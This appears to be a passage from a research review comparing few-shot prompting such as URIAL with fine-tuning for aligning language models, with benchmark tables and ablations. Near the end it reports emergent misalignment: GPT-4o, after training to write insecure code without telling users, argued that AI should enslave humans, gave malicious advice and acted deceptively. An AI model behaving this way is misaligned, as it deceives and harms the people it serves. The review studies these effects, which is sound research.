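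Their test set has 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored the answers to the 800 ordinary ones for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the 200 harmful or manipulative ones for safety. Each score runs from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average of the six scores.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, question in a template, no examples | 2.90 | – | 3.33 |
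| Base model, three plain examples | 3.18 | – | – |
| Base model, three retrieved examples | 3.72 | – | – |
| Base model, URIAL with one example | – | – | 4.62 |
| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight examples | 4.37 | 4.62 | – |
| Developer's fine-tuned model | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The plain examples answer correctly but tersely. The retrieved examples follow a method from *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023), which searched 9,716 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5 for those closest to each incoming question. URIAL beat both kinds of examples and came close to the chat model on Llama-2-7B. On the other two base models, it beat the developer's fine-tuned version. Another set of three examples scored almost the same on Mistral-7B (4.64), so URIAL's success did not depend on one particular set.

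On Llama-2-7B, safety, one of the six aspects scored, accounts for more than half of URIAL's lead over retrieved examples. The safety score was 1.97 with plain examples, 2.17 with retrieved ones and 4.29 with URIAL, probably because URIAL contains a refusal and an instruction that permits refusals. On the other five aspects, URIAL averaged 4.34, almost the same as Llama-2-chat's 4.36. With eight examples, including an extra one on safety, URIAL's safety score rose to 4.97, but all its other scores fell.

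A tie is easier to reach in this test because the demonstrations imitate the style of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's models did the scoring. Lin and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by collecting human comparisons of pairs of answers, which agreed with the GPT judgments 87.8% of the time. That is reassuring, though people may also be biased toward polished lists.

The more serious problem is that the scores are close to the top of the scale. GPT-4 scored 4.80 on the same test, only 0.06 more than Llama-2-70B with URIAL. A test that barely separates those two systems can't show that a prompt matches fine-tuning in general. Lin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scenarios they evaluated.

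Later studies also use the name URIAL for slightly different prompts. Huang and colleagues tested a version that replaces the detective example with the turkey example. Another version, used in the work on newer models described below, has examples about renewable energy, an arithmetic problem and the turkey, but no example of a refusal.

### Tasks unlike the demonstrations

Huang and colleagues went beyond open-ended questions and tested Llama 2 on four benchmarks that bear little resemblance to the URIAL examples. NaturalQuestions consists of factual questions. T-Eval breaks the use of software tools into steps such as planning and choosing a tool. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, scored from 1 to 10. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions, and whether a response follows them can be checked objectively.

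They compared the prompted base model with Llama-2-chat and with two models they fine-tuned from the same base. They trained one on Alpaca, about 56,000 answers written by GPT-4, and the other on LIMA, 1,000 answers that people had prepared with care. The base model's prompt always included the three URIAL queries, so its results are zero-shot only with respect to the benchmark. The table shows results for the largest models, which have 70 billion parameters. For prompting, the first figure is for the default URIAL prompt, and the second is for the variant with answers by GPT-4, which had done best in earlier trials.

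| Test | Base, no prompt | Base with examples | Chat model | Trained on Alpaca | Trained on LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (%) | 42.2 | 34.3 / 33.4 | 29.4 | 32.0 | 34.0 |
| T-Eval | – | 46.9 / 57.9 | 41.3 | 42.6 | 17.6 |
| MT-Bench (of 10) | 3.46 | 5.34 / 5.68 | 6.31 | 4.83 | 4.68 |
| IFEval (%) | 30.9 | 31.1 / 33.9 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 31.0 |

On NaturalQuestions, the base model with nothing added scored highest, followed by the prompted model and then the chat model. Huang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of alignment reduce a model's ability to use its knowledge, but that prompting reduces it less. The scoring could also explain these results, because an answer counts as correct only if the right phrase appears in its first sentence, which favours a model that states the fact immediately.

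Adding a system prompt to the chat model lowered its score from 29.4% to 18.0% without changing its weights or whatever knowledge they hold. At 7 billion parameters, removing the headings from the URIAL prompt cut the score from 27.5% to 17.8%. Much of the difference between methods could therefore come from the form of the answers.

Other studies disagree about whether fine-tuning reduces a model's knowledge. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), base models generally outperformed their chat versions on specialist subjects. The losses were largest for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, while Llama-3.1-8B lost little and sometimes gained. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests knowledge of real-world statistics. The fine-tuned version equalled or beat the base model in every family tested, including Llama 3 and Gemma 3, though all the models did poorly. Fine-tuning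 evidently does not always reduce knowledge, so the result on NaturalQuestions may be partly specific to Llama 2.

The T-Eval scores come from only 100 sampled questions, so chance alone can easily move them by 5 points. The 13-billion-parameter model beat its chat version by 5.7 points with the default prompt but lost by 4.1 with the variant chosen as best, so its result is inconclusive. The best 70-billion setup's lead of 16.6 points looks impressive and is harder to attribute to chance. However, the two fine-tuned rivals were suspiciously weak. They scored zero or close to it on retrieving the right tool, perhaps because training on ordinary questions and answers left them unable to produce the required format.

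IFEval gives the clearest evidence against prompting. Its scoring needs no model judge, its sample is larger, and the chat model scored 11.6 points higher than the base model even with the better prompt. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, the base model did worse with the URIAL prompt than with no prompt. At 7 billion, its average fell from 26.5% to 20.6%, while the chat model reached 41.5%. A demonstration of a friendly numbered list does little to help a model meet exact requirements, and may even make it less likely to meet them.

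Meta trained the chat model on both written answers and human preferences, which three examples in the prompt could not replace. At 70 billion parameters, three examples did about as well on IFEval as fine-tuning on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and better on MT-Bench. But fine-tuning on Alpaca's larger training set raised the IFEval score almost to the chat model's level. Huang and colleagues used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute for both the LIMA and Alpaca models, and compressed the 70-billion-parameter model to 4 bits per weight, so full training at full precision might have given different gaps.

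### Newer base models and the second turn

If the weights already hold everything an assistant needs, stronger base models should depend less on fine-tuning. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested this using MT-Bench scores for nine base models, including GPT-4-Base, the rarely released model underlying GPT-4. Some of the scores come from URIAL's code repository.

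| Base model | First turn: URIAL / fine-tuned | Second turn: URIAL / fine-tuned | Average: URIAL / fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
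| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 | 5.75 / 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

URIAL outscored fine-tuning on the first turn only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, the same two base models for which Lin and colleagues had reported wins. Fine-tuning's lead grew on newer models. Between the second and third generations of Llama, the score of the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model rose from 7.20 to 8.74, while that of the base model with URIAL fell from 7.11 to 6.40. Either newer fine-tuning adds more, or a prompt written for older models suits newer ones less well. Zhao and colleagues consider the second explanation plausible. In a separate trial, examples that helped one base model sometimes lowered the scores of another.

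The losses are largest on the second turn. GPT-4-Base scored 7.96 for its first answers, a point behind GPT-4, but 5.04 for its replies to follow-up questions, four points behind. URIAL's demonstrations all end after one exchange, so they include no example of a follow-up question.

Zhao and colleagues tested that explanation by extending each demonstration to two turns. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. Leaving the original single-turn demonstrations unchanged and adding three new two-turn examples in a separately labelled group raised it to 6.71. The fine-tuned model scored 7.73. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, extending the demonstrations raised the score by only 0.13, while adding the new examples raised it by 0.76. The lack of two-turn demonstrations thus explains part of the weakness, and the size of that part depends on the base model.

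The size of these gaps also depends on how a study runs the benchmark. For Llama-2-70B, Huang and colleagues found that the chat model scored almost a full point higher than the default URIAL prompt, whereas Zhao and colleagues report a difference of 0.09. For Llama-2-7B with URIAL, the two studies report averages of 3.35 and 4.83. With only 80 conversations and a model as judge, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little, but the gap of 2.5 points for GPT-4 is large enough to be meaningful.

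One possible source of such disagreements is decoding, the procedure for picking each token from the model's predicted probabilities. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely, which stops a base model from repeating itself endlessly. Lin and colleagues had used zero temperature in their experiments and also applied a repetition penalty in their MT-Bench code, neither of which is a standard MT-Bench setting.

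With both in place, Mistral-7B-v0.2 reached 6.61 on the first turn without examples, and URIAL added only 0.39. Mistral's scores without examples fell sharply at some higher temperatures, while the fine-tuned model scored about the same under every setting. On this benchmark, much of the apparent effect of URIAL's examples came from the decoding. Fine-tuning also lets a user change the temperature and still get a working assistant, a benefit that a comparison at one well-chosen setting would miss.

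The examples still help. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo and the win rate is corrected for length. Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of the comparisons without examples and 12.0% with a single high-quality example. On Llama-3.1-8B, ten examples raised the rate from 3.0% to 15.1%. Evidently, a model's answers can score respectably out of ten and still lose nearly every direct comparison with a strong assistant's.

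### The same examples in the prompt and in training

All the comparisons so far use a handful of examples in the prompt but thousands of answers or preferences for training, so a lead for fine-tuning could come from the data rather than the change in the weights. In the version of their study presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, Zhao and colleagues addressed this by drawing the examples for both methods from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality questions and answers generated with a strong model. They either put the examples in the prompt or fine-tuned the base model on them, and repeated each run with several random selections.

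On Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting with examples and fine-tuning on them gave almost identical first-turn scores on MT-Bench for up to 50 examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. For single questions, a developer with only a few good examples can therefore put them in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, with no loss in quality.

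Adding examples to Llama-3.1-8B's prompt stopped helping after about 10 to 30, even though over 200 would fit. Choosing examples for their effect on the benchmark score raised its first-turn score to 7.81, below the official fine-tuned model's 8.27. By contrast, fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 kept improving as the training set grew.

The Bayesian account from the previous section could explain the plateau. If the demonstrations mainly establish that a helpful assistant is speaking, a few are enough and later ones add little. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that a model infers the style of response from its prompt, but that further examples give too weak a signal for it to learn much more. If so, the continued gains from fine-tuning Mistral must have another source.

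Adding single-turn examples to the prompt lowered the second-turn score until it fell below that of the base model with no examples. Fine-tuning on single-turn examples raised the score, and with the full set Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored close to its official fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning therefore improved performance on follow-up questions even though the training data contained none. This is the best-controlled evidence that the method matters as well as the data, but it comes from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues did not extend the comparison to safety.

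A lower-quality collection, Evol-Instruct, gave worse results with both methods. The drop after fine-tuning was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B than for Mistral-7B-v0.2, which may mean that better pretraining can partly make up for worse examples.

### Better prompts and newer models

One response to these results is to write a better prompt. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured how much each candidate example raised a base model's scores, had GPT-4o rewrite the best ones in different styles, and searched for combinations of three. They used 50 questions to choose the examples and excluded those questions from the final test.

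The gains over URIAL were small. On the remaining questions from Lin and colleagues' test set, the version with two informative answers and a refusal scored 4.16 against URIAL's 4.15 on Llama-2-7B, and 4.60 against 4.50 on Mistral-7B. On OLMo-7B, whose input limit required a shortened prompt, it scored 3.48 against 3.51. A version with no refusal did best on MT-Bench, raising the average on Llama-2-7B from 4.70 to 4.93, but its safety score on that model was 2.81, compared with 4.42 for URIAL.

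Hua and colleagues also report that Mistral-7B-v0.1 with their prompt beat its official fine-tuned version on all three of their benchmarks. That fine-tuned version was weak, though. URIAL had already beaten it on Lin and colleagues' test, and it scored 6.85 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.64 for Mistral's next fine-tuned model. The result shows that careful prompting can beat mediocre fine-tuning, but not how it would compare with the best. As in the earlier studies, the judge was a GPT model.

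Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) make a narrower comparison with much more recent models in *MedUPS*. In their test, a model reads part of a real medical case report and answers a question about what comes next, such as which scan to order. They call a model "aligned" once it has trained on this task, so the word refers to a diagnostic skill, not to helpfulness or honesty. All the models had already learned to follow instructions before this training.

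| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, supervised training on the task | 59.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reinforcement learning on the task | 66.7% | 59.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-3-8B | 37.8% | 39.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-3-8B, supervised training on the task | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-3-8B, reinforcement learning on the task | 44.4% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 60.9% | 60.4% |

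Ben Shoham and colleagues conclude that demonstrations do not substitute for alignment. The table supports this conclusion for this task, because training improved both models far more than five examples did, and the examples lowered most of the scores. HuatuoGPT-3-8B, a medical model, gained slightly from the examples, perhaps because they showed it the required format.

Ben Shoham and colleagues, however, describe the prompting results as a lower bound on what prompting can achieve. Each example gave only the final answer, without reasoning, and they suspect that this led models that normally reason at length to answer too quickly. The judge also came from the same DeepSeek family as the model that supplied the training reward. When GPT-5.6 judged the best model instead, that model's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 58.0%, so its lead over GPT-5.6 sol is uncertain.

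Fine-tuning can also help a model make better use of examples. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen at detecting illegal promotions, with 32 similar examples in every prompt. The tuned version did better in all three families, so prompting and fine-tuning can work together, at least on a classification task with one right label. For open-ended conversation, however, Zhao and colleagues found that adding URIAL to a fine-tuned Mistral model lowered its MT-Bench average from 7.55 to 7.21.

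*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows how large a gap a prompt would have to close on a more current base model. This pilot study gave the base and fine-tuned versions of OLMo-3-7B the same prompts but did not test demonstrations. The fine-tuned version refused 19 to 34 percentage points more often, depending on whether the prompt presented the request as a safety evaluation, as real use or neutrally. It complied harmfully 13 to 23 points less often. Running the base model on the same requests with URIAL in its prompt would show how much of that difference three examples can make up.

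Even a good result from such a test would be hard to interpret, because recent base models may already have been trained on text written by AI assistants. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that no one can rule out that base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes Qwen3 base models as more "alignment-ready" than Llama 3 base models, because they tend to produce orderly, numbered answers where Llama 3 repeats itself or echoes the prompt. Either better pretraining or a larger share of chatbot text in the training data could explain this difference.

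If the second explanation is right, a prompt that turns such a model into an assistant relies partly on fine-tuning that someone else did earlier. This can hardly explain the results of Askell and colleagues, whose models date from 2021, before chatbot transcripts were common on the web. Their prompt still worked, even though their base models had to learn what a helpful assistant sounds like from text written by people.

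## What the examples contribute: word-level comparisons and ablations

If a base model answers all kinds of questions well with URIAL's three examples in its prompt, most of what it needs must already be in its weights. To find out what the examples add, researchers have compared base and aligned models one token at a time, trained models on deliberately incomplete examples, and removed or scrambled parts of the prompt.

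### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use when it interacts with people. If that is right, fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples should be enough to align it.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes LIMA, a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, without human rankings or reinforcement learning. The questions in these examples covered many topics, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other assistants. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than the other assistant's in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on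 human feedback, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4.

This result fits the hypothesis but tests only part of it. The crowd workers chose the answer they preferred, and a model can win such a comparison on style without showing what else it can do. LIMA looked weaker on safety, although its training set included 13 troubling requests with carefully written refusals. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. Ten prompts are too few to establish a firm rate, but recognising a disguised harmful request takes more than knowing the right format for an answer.

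### Comparing two models token by token

To look for more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues had an aligned model answer a question, always taking its most likely token. Then, for each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the aligned model's answer up to that point, and ranked every next token by the base model's probability. The base rank, η, is where the aligned model's token falls in this ranking. They call a position unshifted if η = 1, marginal if η is 2 or 3, and shifted if η is greater than 3.

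In one example, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat receives the question "What breed dog is the smallest?" Its answer opens by thanking the user for asking, which is not an obvious continuation for the base model when it has only the question. "Thank" often appears at shifted positions. But once the text reads "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can fluently complete the answer. "Chihuahua" and most of the words giving the dog's weight and length are at unshifted positions.

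Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the aligned models' tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The other 7.8%, or about 16 tokens in a 200-token answer, were at shifted positions. Mistral's fine-tuned model and Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of Llama 2, gave similar results. The frequently shifted tokens included greetings, words that introduce a list, and "Remember", which leads into a closing reminder. Others, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "However", often begin a refusal or a warning. The aligned and base models differed most at the start of an answer.

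Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment mainly teaches a model the language style of an assistant, while the knowledge in its answers comes from pretraining. The Chihuahua example supports the claim about knowledge, because the polite opening contains no hint of the answer. It is much less clear whether the remaining differences are mostly stylistic.

### Why a few tokens can matter a lot

The percentage of shifted tokens weights every token equally, although some tokens determine what the rest of the answer will say. Suppose someone asks for help with a crime and the aligned model replies, "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that." Perhaps only "sorry" and "cannot" are shifted, because a base model given the opening of a refusal is likely to finish it. The two models then barely differ by this measure, even though the base model might not refuse if it wrote the whole answer itself.

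Lin and colleagues report large differences in safety between base and chat models. With only the question in a template, base Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety, while its chat version scored 5.00. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the scores were 1.50 and 5.00. A model's safety can therefore change greatly even when most of its tokens stay the same.

The method also helps the base model because at every step it continues text that the aligned model has written, so its own departures never build up. The two models' first choices differ at 22.3% of positions. If those positions were spread evenly, a base model writing alone would first depart from the aligned model's answer at about the fourth or fifth token on average. Because the differences cluster near the start, it would probably depart sooner. It might then produce a list of quiz questions instead of what it could have written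 about Chihuahuas. The same problem affects longer reasoning, where the base model may only need to carry out the next obvious step once the aligned model has chosen a method.

Zhao and colleagues ran a related test on 25 questions with high-quality answers, feeding the same answer to several versions of Mistral-7B-v0.2 and comparing their predictions at each token. The URIAL prompt substantially changed the base model's predictions for only the first few tokens. After that, they were nearly the same with or without the prompt. A likely reason is that the opening words of a good answer establish the style and the kind of speaker, as the demonstrations do. Fine-tuning on as few as three examples changed the predictions throughout the answer, and fine-tuning on 4,000 changed them more, though a larger change is not necessarily a better one.

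Even if alignment changes few tokens, it may be hard to work out which ones to change. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare this to chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but finding and correcting the other 5% could be very complicated.

### How simple the change can be

To see whether a simple change would do, Hewitt and colleagues wrote one by hand. They multiplied the probabilities of base Llama-2-7B by those of a small set of rules:

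p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here x is the text so far, w is a possible next token, and Z(x) scales the results so they add up to 1. One rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, a second changes the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, and a third makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. None of the rules depends on what the user asked.

An automated judge compared the answers with those of the same model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons alone and 24.4% with the rules, where 50% would mean equal quality. Dropping any one rule cut the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The rule against repetition resembles the penalty in URIAL's decoding settings, which helped Mistral-7B-v0.2 produce decent answers without demonstrations. A crude adjustment can therefore make a base model answer questions some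 of the time. Hewitt and colleagues print three of the answers and acknowledge that only one is really good.

The idea for the rules came from the same researchers' fine-tuning experiments, which tested what parts of a training example a model needs. Ordinary instruction tuning raises p(answer | question). Response tuning leaves the question blank and raises only p(answer), so the model never sees which answer belongs to which question. After response tuning on the LIMA answers, Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons with the version trained on complete question-answer pairs.

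Base models can already match answers to questions. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability a model gives to a question's proper answer with the probability it gives to a good answer to a different question. Base Llama-2-7B gave the proper answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version did (77.4%). The base model fails to respond because all answers are unlikely compared with other continuations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model is 1,000 times as likely to continue with another question as with a wrong answer, and 10 times as likely to give the right answer as the wrong one. It then gives the right answer about 1% of the time. If training makes every answer 1,000 times more likely relative to the other question, the right answer's share rises to 83%, even though the training contained no information about which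 answer was right.

Answers often hint at their questions, which could have made the task too easy. Just under 10% of LIMA's answers begin by rephrasing the question. Removing most of this rephrasing made almost no difference on OLMo-7B, another base model, where the response-tuned version still won 43.3% of comparisons. Base models may also have already seen instruction data, but this is less of a concern with OLMo because its developers did not intentionally include any in pretraining.

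In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) found the same effect in four newer base models. People rated 90% of the answers from response-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B as acceptable. On Llama-3.1-8B, raters saw no difference in helpfulness between response-tuned and instruction-tuned models in 72 to 82% of comparisons, but chose the instruction-tuned model more often in the rest. An and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned model's answers often had a format better suited to the request, so pairing questions with answers does add something.

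They also added 100 to 500 refusals to the training answers, again without the requests that had prompted them. The models learned to refuse harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on complete pairs, though they needed more examples. Each refusal explained the safety policy behind it, so the training text still described what to refuse, but the models had to identify which new requests the policies covered.

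Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer general questions even when the training answers are of a different kind. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on one narrow task at a time and tested it on general questions. Its win rate against the instruction-tuned model was 23.7% after training on maths problems, 22.9% after poems, 16.9% after Python code and 14.6% after recipes. The maths-trained model answered most questions in ordinary prose, but it tended to add the marker and number that ended every solution in its training data. The model trained on chess games replied to nearly everything with more chess and won only 2.1%.

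### Skills that good style can hide

These studies mainly measured whether answers looked good to a human or model judge. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with definite right answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the maths version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses, it chose the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the maths version 0.24%.

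The number of examples needed also depended on what the model was learning. About 100 examples removed most of the formatting mistakes that fine-tuning could remove, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling as the training set grew into the thousands. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Their results do rule out the claim that a few examples are enough for every task.

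The results are weaker evidence that fine-tuning created the mathematical ability. An and colleagues gave base Llama-3.1-8B eight worked solutions in its prompt, and it answered 55.7% of GSM8K problems correctly without any fine-tuning. The two studies used slightly different models and set-ups, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But a base model that scores this well with eight examples evidently had much of the ability already, and the LIMA examples did not bring it out. The LIMA result therefore shows the danger of judging a model by its style more clearly than it shows which abilities the weights lacked.

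### Removing parts of the prompt

Huang and colleagues tested every combination of three parts of the URIAL prompt: the format (the headings and symbols that separate questions from answers), the system prompt and the three examples. They ran Llama 2 base models on 100 ordinary and 100 safety-related requests. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the average covers six qualities, including safety.

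| Prompt contains | Average: 7B | 13B | 70B | Safety: 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Format | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 | 1.47 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| System prompt | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 | 2.92 | 3.85 | 1.55 |
| Format and system prompt | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
| Examples | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 | 4.17 | 4.70 | 4.99 |
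| Format and examples | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 4.81 | 4.97 |
| System prompt and examples | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 | 5.00 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| All three | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |

Every prompt with examples had a higher average than every prompt without them, whatever the size of the model. The smallest model scored 4.28 with examples alone, while the largest scored 3.81 with the format and system prompt but no examples. With the examples present, the format and system prompt made little difference to the average.

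In that comparison, the examples got the small model to write fuller and livelier answers, which the judge rewarded, but they did not make it more accurate than the large model. On the individual scores, the small model led by 1.30 points on engagement, 1.12 on depth and 0.56 on helpfulness, and its answers were more than twice as long. The large model, which had no examples, was marginally ahead on factuality, at 4.15 to 4.12.

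Safety follows a different pattern. The large model with the format and system prompt scored 4.43, higher than the small model with examples alone (4.17), so instructions can account for much of a model's safety if the model is capable enough. All three models were less safe with the format than with the question alone, probably because the format made them more likely to answer harmful requests as well as harmless ones. When examples were already present, adding the system prompt made the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models safer and slightly less helpful. The largest model did not become less helpful. It scored very low with only the system prompt because it wrote almost nothing, with answers about a twelfth as long as when the format was added.

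One of the three examples is a refusal, which probably accounts for much of the safety gain, but this experiment can't isolate its effect because the three examples are always included or omitted together. Hua and colleagues' own prompt without a refusal scored far lower on safety than URIAL.

When answers written by GPT-4 replaced the original ones in URIAL's examples, the two smaller models always scored lower, while the largest almost always scored higher. Changing the wording of the system prompt or the style of the headings had less effect.

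### Mismatching the questions and answers

If demonstrations mainly convey style, it should not matter much whether each answer fits its question. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of Min and colleagues' *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), giving the examples random labels does little harm to results on classification and multiple-choice tasks. A prompt might label a glowing film review "negative", and the model would still classify new reviews about as well as with correct labels.

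Zhao and colleagues tried something similar with open-ended requests. They altered the URIAL demonstrations in several ways and recorded first-turn MT-Bench scores out of 10. They repeated the test with three further demonstrations that they had selected for raising scores on that benchmark.

| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
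|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

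Mismatched answers were usually worse than no demonstrations at all, so Min and colleagues' finding does not hold in this setting. A likely reason is that a random label still shows the model which labels are available and where to put them. But an answer about turkeys after a question about renewable energy shows an assistant that ignores what people ask, which is evidence for the wrong kind of speaker in the Bayesian account.

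The damage also depended on how poorly the answers fitted the questions. With three demonstrations, using random answers from the same category, such as one coding answer in place of another, left the scores close to those with no demonstrations. Answers from other categories, which usually had the wrong style as well as the wrong content, lowered the scores far more. The results with six demonstrations follow this pattern less clearly, though some of that variation is probably noise, because the test had 80 questions and a model judged the responses.

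Removing the questions from three demonstrations made almost no difference, with the answers alone scoring within 0.12 points of the complete pairs on both models. An and colleagues also removed the questions from a version of URIAL that includes a refusal, and the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B stayed similar on all six qualities, including safety. This matches the results from response tuning, since a model that can already connect answers with questions doesn't need demonstrations of how to do it. But URIAL's answers usually begin by restating the question, so deleting the questions removes less information than it seems to.

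With six demonstrations, complete question-answer pairs scored higher than answers alone, by 0.41 points on Mistral and 0.83 on Llama. This may mean that the questions become useful as more demonstrations are added. But Zhao and colleagues had selected the extra demonstrations as complete pairs, using the same benchmark, which gives complete pairs an advantage.

Questions without answers lowered the scores of both base models, perhaps because a list of questions prompts the model to write another question. The score of the fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 fell even further, from 7.92 with no demonstrations to 4.29. Zhao and colleagues read its responses and found that it sometimes tried to answer every question in the prompt.

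### What the model has to supply itself

The evidence therefore best supports the view that URIAL's demonstrations only show the model that an assistant is speaking, how long and detailed its answers are, and, if one demonstration is a refusal, that the assistant sometimes declines. The model itself has to supply the facts, the reasoning and the connection between question and answer.

If so, demonstrations should help least on tasks that require more than good presentation. Zhao and colleagues' scores for the eight MT-Bench categories, averaged over both turns, partly support this. On Llama-3.1-8B, the base model with URIAL came within a point of the fine-tuned model on the humanities (9.00 against 9.80) and on science and technology (8.00 against 8.60). It was far behind on extracting information from text (5.95 against 8.78) and on maths (3.25 against 6.50), even though one of URIAL's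 three demonstrations was a correctly solved arithmetic problem. Each category has only about ten questions, and the pattern varies between models. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, URIAL and fine-tuning scored almost the same on maths (3.35 and 3.40) because neither made the model good at it.

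## Experiments in which examples make aligned models behave worse

If three good examples can make a base model act like an assistant, a few bad ones might make an aligned model stop acting like one. The additive formula implies that testing with an empty prompt would do little to reveal this risk, because two models with almost the same score can differ widely after a few contrary demonstrations. Since 2025, researchers have found some models that behave well on an empty prompt but badly after certain examples, and others that the same examples do not affect.

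### Emergent misalignment

This work began with fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The resulting model also misbehaved on topics unrelated to code, arguing that AI should enslave humans, giving malicious advice and acting deceptively. Emergent misalignment is this effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour on many subjects. Later studies often reuse the paper's eight open-ended test questions, such as how to make money quickly, and have a second model score the answers.

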